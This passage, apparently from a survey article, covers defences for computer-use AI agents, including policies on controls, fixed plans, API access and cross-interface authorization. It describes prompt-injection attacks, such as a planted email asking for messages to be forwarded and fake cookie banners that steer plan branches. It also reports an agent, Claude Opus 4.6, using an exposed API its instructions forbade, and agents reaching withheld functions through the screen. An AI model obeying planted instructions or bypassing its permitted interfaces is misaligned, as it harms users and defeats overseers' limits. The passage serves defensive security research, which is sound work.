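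In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy allows the agent to send an email only if it is from Alice, goes to addresses at her workplace, and has "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the request doesn't require it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent finished an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. It finished none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the mail. Conseca let it forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

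These tests are small, and the agent worked through typed commands with names like `send_email`, not a screen. On a screen, a rule against `delete_email` would have nothing to attach to.

Conseca also depends on what its policy writer can infer from the request. The policy writer can't write a good policy for "do what my manager's email asks", because the necessary information is in the email, which it must not read. The fixed-policy verifier that Wang and colleagues tested on permission screens had a similar limitation. It is also easy to misjudge which information to trust. Conseca's prototype trusted file names, but the sender of an email chooses the name of an attachment. If an invoice agent saved a stranger's attachments, the stranger might be able to influence its later policies through the file names.

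VeriSafe Agent brings rules of this kind to the screen by asking developers for help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, have developers declare the facts that matter in their app, such as the restaurant and time of a booking. Developers also add code to the relevant buttons that reports what a tap is about to change, before the tap takes effect. A model translates the user's request into logical rules about those facts. For a request to book restaurant R before 7 p.m. today, the main rule is roughly:

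*restaurant = R and date = today and time < 19:00 and table available → reserve*

If the agent tries to book restaurant S, the rule isn't satisfied and the booking doesn't go through. The researchers estimate that each declared fact takes five to ten lines of code.

The researchers tested this on 300 instructions for 18 popular apps. Half of the instructions matched a recorded series of actions, and half had a detail changed so that they no longer did, such as "newly released books" in place of "top-selling books". VeriSafe Agent classified between 94.3% and 98.33% of them correctly, depending on the version, which is impressive given how subtle the mismatches were. But the apps were commercial and the researchers didn't have their code, so they labelled the screens by hand, a job that developers would do in practice.

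The rules can also help an agent finish its work, because a blocked agent learns which condition it failed to meet. On 25 harder tasks, the agent finished 10 by itself. With feedback from VeriSafe Agent, it finished 19, or 23 when the system could reuse rules that had worked before. Checks by a second model didn't help the agent finish any of the tasks it had failed.

VeriSafe Agent is better suited to catching honest mistakes than to stopping attacks, because it applies its strict check only to actions that the agent itself marks as critical. For other actions, it issues a warning and lets the action through if the agent repeats it. An agent misled by a planted message might not mark the forwarding of fifty emails as critical. Lee and colleagues also use a model to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". This is useful for dates, but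 it could confuse two suppliers with similar names.

None of these rules limits what the agent sees. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) limits both what the agent sees and what it does. Each permission pairs an action, such as reading or writing, with a resource, such as the calendar entries for October 15. An agent with permission to read that day can't see the rest of the month, even if the web page shows it to the user. For the invoice task, the equivalent would be permission to read one message in the mailbox, although the agent would still have to find it first. This protection depends on the website's developers mapping each part of the page to the right resource, and on the user granting the right permissions.

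### A plan written before the agent looks

Rules attached to controls check each step but let the agent choose its own route, whereas a fixed plan sets the route in advance. The idea of a fixed plan comes from CaMeL, a design for agents with API tools, in which a model first writes a program to carry out the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that other software can then analyse this program before it runs.

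Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that use a screen. The work is split between two models and an ordinary program:

- The planner is a model that receives the user's request and never sees the screen. It writes the whole plan at the start.
- The perception model sees the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as where a button is. It can't add steps.
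- The interpreter is a program that carries out the plan, passing questions to the perception model and using its answers.

The planner doesn't know what will be on the screen, so it prepares branches for different possibilities. The plan repeatedly asks for a description of the screen, checks it against an expectation, and only then acts. A shortened plan for the invoice task might look like this:

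```
if not check(look(), "the mail application is open"):
    click(find("mail application icon"))
click(find("search box"))
type("invoice march")
press("Return")
if check(look(), "a March invoice is listed"):
    click(find("the message with the March invoice"))
    click(find("Save Attachment"))
    click(find("Invoices folder"))
    click(find("button that confirms the save"))
else:
    stop("no invoice found")
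```

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward fifty emails to a stranger. The planner finishes before anything reads this message. The perception model reads it, but can only return a description, a location or a verdict on whether the screen matches an expectation. No step in the plan fills in a forwarding address, and the message can't add such a step. The attacker can't change which steps exist or the conditions that connect them, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

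Zhu and Wang describe Secure-CUA, a related defense in which the agent commits to an action before looking at the untrusted parts of the screen. It is narrower than CaMeL for computer use, which commits to every action in the task.

### Why planning ahead is expensive on a screen

A plan for API tools can be short because each tool returns a known type of result. For example, `search_messages` returns a list of messages, which may be empty. A click in a graphical interface may instead lead to a cookie banner, a login page or an offer to try the new version of the mailbox, and the planner has to allow for all of these without seeing which has appeared.

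Suppose that a task takes six steps, and each may produce the expected screen, a pop-up or an error. If every combination needed its own continuation, the planner would have to prepare for:

*3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729 paths*

A plan fixed in advance needs far fewer cases if its branches rejoin. A routine that closes a pop-up and returns to the main plan needs writing only once for each step, which gives 6 × 3 = 18 cases. This works only if the routine returns the application to the screen the plan expects. If closing the pop-up also clears the search, the rest of the plan will be wrong.

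Foerster and colleagues give their planner general instructions for common interruptions, so it can concentrate on what is particular to the task. The plans are still long:

| | API tools (AgentDojo) | Screen, basic instructions | Screen, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half of a plan for the screen is fallbacks that a given run never uses, but they are necessary. On 60 tasks, basic plans solved 11 within three attempts and detailed plans solved 35.

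### What the fixed plans could do

The researchers tested their system on OSWorld. They took the tasks that each of three agents had solved without protection, and had the same agent's model act as the eyes for a fixed plan:

| Perception model | Tasks it solved without protection | Solved with a fixed plan, first attempt | Solved with a fixed plan, within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
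| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

Foerster and colleagues summarize the last row as retaining up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That is accurate for five attempts, but on the first attempt the system retained 28%. The researchers also limited the unprotected Claude to 15 steps to save time and money. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% with a limit of 50 steps.

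The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but that improvement comes from allowing three attempts. UI-TARS alone solved 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can grade automatically. With fixed plans, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds assumes that somebody can tell which one worked and that the failures did no harm. A benchmark resets the computer between attempts, but in a real mailbox the effects of failed attempts remain. If the third plan succeeds, the first two may have left a duplicate file or opened messages that the user had kept unread. For tasks that send or buy something, only the first attempt is a fair measure.

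Even so, the results are better than one might expect from a planner that has no access to the screen. Most of the difference between runs seems to come from the planner, since the three perception models solved almost the same share of a common set of 60 tasks. On a smaller set, GPT-5's plans solved 12 of 17 tasks, more than any of the other eight planners' did. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer planners would probably narrow the gap. The overhead is moderate, at about 1.88 times the tokens of the unprotected agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step, still without showing it the screen's contents, needed about 29.6 times as many and did no better on the first attempt.

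Better planning won't help with tasks whose steps are in the untrusted material. If the March message contains only a link and instructions for downloading the invoice, the planner would have had to guess those instructions in advance. It could have written a branch for "the invoice is behind a link", but not one with the steps for that supplier's website.

### When false content picks the branch

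A fixed plan limits which steps the agent can take, but the screen still influences which of them run and where the clicks land. An attacker who can put something on the screen, such as an advertisement, can try to make the perception model report a situation that isn't real. If this works, the agent follows the branch that the planner wrote for that situation. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering.

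Their main example uses cookie banners. Nearly every plan for the web has a step that closes them, so an attacker can count on it. If an advertisement looks enough like a cookie banner, the agent may click on it while following its plan exactly, and end up on a website of the attacker's choosing.

The researchers tried two defences and found attacks that got past each. One defence compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to check the first model's judgement. Making the second model stricter caught more false banners, but it also rejected real ones, which the agent needed to close.

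The original CaMeL also enforces policies on the data that flows through a plan. A policy might stop a confidential file from going to an outsider, for example. Foerster and colleagues left these policies out because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. In the invoice plan, `click(find("Save Attachment"))` clicks whatever location the perception model returns. If the model returns the location of Delete, the interpreter clicks Delete, so fixing the sequence of inputs in advance does not fix their effects.

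Steering is still much harder to exploit than an ordinary planted instruction. To get fifty emails forwarded, an attacker would need several false answers in a row, at steps where the plan happened to click and type the right things. Foerster and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew the task and could roughly predict the plan. For an invoice agent, the realistic danger is probably a single wrong click, which can still do serious harm.

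Fallbacks can make a fixed plan too permissive. A planner may write a branch that opens the web version of the mailbox if Save Attachment is missing, and another that signs in with a saved password. These branches make the plan more reliable, but they also permit actions that the task will usually not need. The plan permits whatever any of its branches permits, and planners tend to add branches to handle every possible screen.

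### Choosing between them

The two methods put the burden in different places:

| | Conditions on controls (CSAgent) | Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL for computer use) |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone know beforehand? | What each sensitive control does and why people use it | Which screens the task may produce and what to do on each |
| What happens on an unforeseen screen? | The agent can carry on, but a missing policy leads to a block or a question | The plan uses a general fallback if it has one, and otherwise fails |
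| Who writes the rules? | A model, once per application, for developers to review | A model, once per request |

Every user of an application has the same CSAgent rules, so a developer can improve them over time in response to complaints, but a plan is written for only one task. Foerster and colleagues list the user's ability to review the plan before it runs as an advantage, but hardly anyone will read 213 lines of code when they only want an invoice. A summary would be easier to read, though the user would then have to trust whatever wrote it.

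CSAgent handles unforeseen controls awkwardly because it sets no policies for buttons that only open menus. A button without a policy may therefore be one of these or a dangerous one that the model missed. Blocking all buttons without a policy would constantly stop the agent, but allowing them all would let it press the dangerous ones.

Follow-up requests are difficult for either method. If the user asks for the invoice and then says "now reply to the supplier", the agent needs new permissions after it has already read untrusted mail. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the system could clear the agent's memory and work out the permissions again, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. With a fixed plan, a new planner would be safe as long as it received only the user's words, but it would then have to find the supplier's message again.

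Each method could also make up for the other's weaknesses. A plan stops a planted message from adding steps, and a lookup like CSAgent's could confirm that the location returned for Save Attachment belongs to that button. Foerster and colleagues suggest translating coordinates into meaningful actions as future work. The lookup would help most in an application like the mail program, where the developer controls the buttons, and less on a web page with advertisements, where the attacker can both draw the false banner and write its label.

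## Does moving the work to APIs solve the problem?

CSAgent works out which function a click will trigger and then checks that function. It would be simpler to let the agent call the function directly instead of clicking. For the invoice task, the agent would get the search, read and save tools and use the screen only for work that no tool covers.

The December 2025 essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes a way to build this. An application's buttons already call functions inside the program, so developers could offer some of those functions to agents through a separate channel that accepts text commands. Each application would register its functions with a broker, a privileged program that passes on the agents' requests, enforces permissions and keeps a log. People would keep the graphical interface, and developers wouldn't have to rewrite the code underneath.

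### What the products do

Anthropic and OpenAI already steer their agents away from the screen. Anthropic gives this order of preference for Cowork and for the command-line version of Claude Code:

| | Cowork | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| First | A connector, such as Gmail or Slack | An MCP server for the service |
| Second | A browser | Shell commands |
| Third | The screen | Claude in Chrome, for browser work |
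| Last | | The screen |

Claude Code's view-only limit on browsers has a similar effect. OpenAI advises Codex users to prefer a dedicated plugin or MCP server for retrieving data and for repeatable operations.

The order mainly reflects speed and precision. Anthropic calls screen control the "broadest and slowest" option, but the shell, which is second in Claude Code's order, can also be very broad. Claude Code can at least run shell commands in a sandbox, whereas screen control works on the user's actual desktop.

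The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a program, called an MCP server, to offer tools to an agent. A sample configuration in OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Model Context Protocol* enables only the `read` and `search` tools from one server. It can also set approval rules for each tool. A user could limit an MCP server for email in the same way.

Android's equivalent is AppFunctions, which lets an app offer functions to agents on the same phone. In February, Google (2026) described it as an early beta. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, it needs Android 16 or later, and developers who want to publish functions for Gemini must apply for a preview.

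Apple's version, App Intents, lets the new Siri act inside other companies' apps, Cult of Mac reported in June 2026. The newsletter *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* (2026) explains that Siri can't trigger an action unless the app exposes it as an intent. That is a fail-safe default, but it leaves gaps in what Siri can do. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a developer complains that data has to fit one of Apple's published categories, so even the hiking app in Apple's sample code has no supported way to let Siri compare trails. Other companies' agents may not benefit at all, because third-party apps have no API for calling another app's intents directly, according to a developer's question at Apple's 2026 conference.

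### Do agents work better without a screen?

The essay also argues that agents perform poorly on graphical interfaces. Language models can recall commands reliably, but they need a lot of training to find and click the right control. It cites a study by Song and colleagues in which agents did significantly better with APIs.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recounts that the best agent in the original OSWorld study solved fewer than 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a revised version of the benchmark without using the accessibility tree or code.

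Several 2026 studies gave agents the same tasks with and without a screen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, used 440 desktop tasks, and *OpenComputer* (2026) used 343. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, used two sets of phone tasks. *MedUIGym* (2026) used 601 clinical tasks, such as searching patient records. These are the scores of the best agents that the researchers ran themselves, except that *MedUIGym* used one model throughout:

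| Tasks | With the screen | With commands or functions |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop (Zhou and colleagues) | 59.1% | 48.2% |
| Desktop (*OpenComputer*) | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Phone, AndroidWorld (Gu and colleagues) | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| Phone, MobileWorld (Gu and colleagues) | 43.2% | 51.9% |
| Clinical, first group (*MedUIGym*) | 44.7 | 64.7 |
| Clinical, second group (*MedUIGym*) | 43.5 | 69.3 |

Neither APIs nor graphical interfaces consistently work better, and the quality of the API functions seems to explain much of the difference. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the available functions could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions checked. Adding the missing functions raised the success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%. The researchers used the tests to identify the missing functions, so 69.3% is an upper bound.

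In one case from *MedUIGym*, an agent working through the screen wanted a patient's full contraceptive history, but one of its searches kept a date filter from an earlier search and covered only 2018 to 2020. A query through a function can specify its own dates, so it depends less on earlier searches.

The gap may be closing for the strongest models. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had one model do four kinds of visual task, such as navigating a 3D scene, with either a graphical interface or a text API for the same operations. The scores differed by at most four points, and the model scored higher with the graphical interface on two of the four kinds of task. However, the researchers had built the graphical software for the agent, which presumably made it easier to use than most office applications.

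Commands are still faster. In *OpenComputer*, the command-line agent took an average of 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for the best screen agent, although the two used different models. But if agents can do most jobs through the screen, companies have less reason to pay for narrow functions, and the control those functions offer becomes a more important reason to build them.

### Missing functions and broad ones

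Many applications still have no suitable API. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) partly addresses this with a system that automatically builds interfaces for agents from existing desktop software. The system produces small, tested operations, with separate commands for reading a document's state. This could help with internal dashboards that would otherwise never get an API.

But a fuller set of functions also gives the agent more power. The functions that Zhou and colleagues added helped their agents finish more tasks. Any one task would need only a few of them, so someone still has to choose the three that the invoice task needs.

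Some owners don't want agents using their services at all. The essay mentions Amazon's legal dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, and the Chinese apps that restricted ByteDance's phone assistant. It points out that many platforms treat users' posts and data as core assets, which an agent could collect at scale. The essay argues that a separate interface would serve these owners better than a ban, because they could distinguish agents from people and set different permissions and rate limits for each. That argument seems reasonable for a bank that wants to let agents check balances but not move money, and less persuasive for a shop that doesn't want agents comparing its prices with a competitor's.

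API permissions can also be much broader than the task requires, as with the `files.read` permission that Surapani and colleagues criticize. On Android, callers need the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission to find and run an app's functions. By itself, that permission doesn't distinguish reading a message from sending one.

Moving an agent from the screen to a command line could give it more access that it doesn't need. Gu and colleagues let their agents use Android's debugging tool, which can read battery history, notification logs and background processes that never appear on any screen. Some of the agents could also query apps' databases directly.

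Even a narrow list of tools has to be enforced. Zhu and Wang cite research showing that hiding an MCP tool from an agent isn't enough, because a script may still be able to call it. The server has to reject the call, just as a business application has to reject an export request when the export button is greyed out.

### The route left open

Suppose none of these problems arises and the mail service offers suitable functions. The user enables searching, reading and saving attachments, but not sending. If the user also leaves screen control on for other jobs, the agent may still be able to send mail through the graphical interface.

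Moving the work to APIs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic explains that Claude may use the screen when it doesn't have a connector or tool for what it needs. An agent that sees only its list of tools can't tell whether the user withheld a missing function or nobody built it. If the missing function is sending email, Claude's next option in either case is to look for a Send button in the mail application. It would need access to the application, but the user may already have approved that for another task in the session.

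Agents do switch between interfaces. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that, in tests on a service that also had a good command-line program, agents used the attached MCP tools exclusively in only 6 of 21 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 used an exposed API even though its instructions had restricted it to the graphical interface.

Developers also have good reasons to give an agent more than one interface, even if removing one would be safer. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an agent solved a net 41 more of 244 desktop tasks with both the screen and a command line than with the screen alone.

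An agent might have at least four ways to send mail, and each needs its own restriction:

| Route | How to close it |
|---|---|
| The mail connector | Leave out the send function |
| A web mailbox | Give the agent a browser that isn't signed in to the mailbox |
| The mail application on the screen | Deny access to the application |
| A shell or script | Keep mail programs and login details out of its reach |

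*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends using the screen only as a fallback to structured calls and applying the same policy to both. MCP doesn't provide such a shared policy. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP's July 2026 authorization rules cover requests to MCP servers but don't address whether the agent could produce the same effect through another interface.

### One check for every route

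Zhu and Wang's *Cross-Interface Authorization*, from October 2026, gives a detailed design for such a shared policy. Their reference system covers 12 kinds of effect, including sending a message, deleting a document, cancelling a calendar event and giving someone access. An agent can produce each of them through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP server.

*12 effects × 5 interfaces = 60 routes*

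The system works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, someone lists every route to each effect. They begin where the effect finally occurs, such as the messaging service, and work backwards to everything that can request it. A program confirms that every listed route passes through a checkpoint.
2. When the agent makes a request, a translator for that route turns it into a standard description of the effect.
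3. The checkpoint compares the description with what the user has authorized and with what the agent has already done. For example, it can stop an agent from reading a confidential document through one interface and sending the contents to an outsider through another.
4. If the request passes, the checkpoint issues a ticket for that effect by that route.
5. Just before the effect occurs, the system translates the request again and confirms that the authorization is still valid and that the target hasn't changed. It then uses up the ticket and records a receipt.

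The policy's decision on an effect is the same for every route, but the agent can't use a ticket issued for one route on another, because routes may have different defaults. For instance, a sharing window might let a colleague read a file, while a command for sharing the same file also lets the colleague edit it. If the agent presents the window's ticket to the command, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply again.

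The receipt helps when a connection fails. If the system can't confirm whether a message went out, it reports the result as indeterminate. If the agent then tries the same request through another interface, the system won't send the message twice.

Zhu and Wang tested 1,732 scenarios on two versions of the reference system, for 3,464 runs, and every run ended as intended. They also worked out how simpler controls would have handled the same scenarios:

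| Control | Scenarios handled correctly |
|---|---|
| A guard on one interface | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy for all interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full system | 1,732 (100%) |

The shared policy missed 292 scenarios. In 96 of them, the agent switched routes after approval; in another 96, the target changed after approval; and in 100, the agent combined permitted steps into a forbidden disclosure.

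The perfect score mostly confirms that the software follows its specification, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and scripted the requests instead of having an AI agent produce them. The percentages also depend on how many scenarios of each kind they included, so a guard on one interface wouldn't necessarily stop a third of real attempts. Still, the comparison illustrates well that guarding the screen achieves little if the command line has no guard.

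The tests also leave out the hardest part of checking a GUI agent. Their graphical requests arrived as completed forms with named fields, each tied to a known submit button. A real agent sends a click at coordinates such as (1106, 640), and someone would have to build software to translate that into "send this message to this person". Shells have a similar problem. Zhu and Wang recommend that a shell or script either offer only a limited set of defined operations or stay outside the protected system, where their guarantee doesn't apply.

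### The routes nobody listed

Zhu and Wang prove that an agent can't get around the policy by switching to another listed interface, but the proof assumes that the list matches the real system exactly. They give the example of an unlisted programming toolkit that reaches the same destination. An agent with that toolkit can ignore the policy, even though the proof still holds for the listed interfaces.

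Complete mediation requires a check on every access. The proof delivers a check on every *listed* access, and people have to make sure that the two are the same. That is hard to do for a long list. If a reviewer has a 99% chance of finding each route, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding all 60 is:

*0.99<sup>60</sup> ≈ 55%*

The list also goes out of date. Zhu and Wang require a new one whenever a relevant button handler, command or tool changes, and the change cancels any outstanding tickets. A company could keep the list current for a few applications it controls. On a personal computer, where applications update themselves, the owner would rarely know that the list had changed.

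Using an account that can't send email avoids much of this problem, because the mail server refuses the request even if it comes by a route that nobody listed. The administrator then has to find every account the agent can use, but there are usually far fewer accounts than ways to use them.
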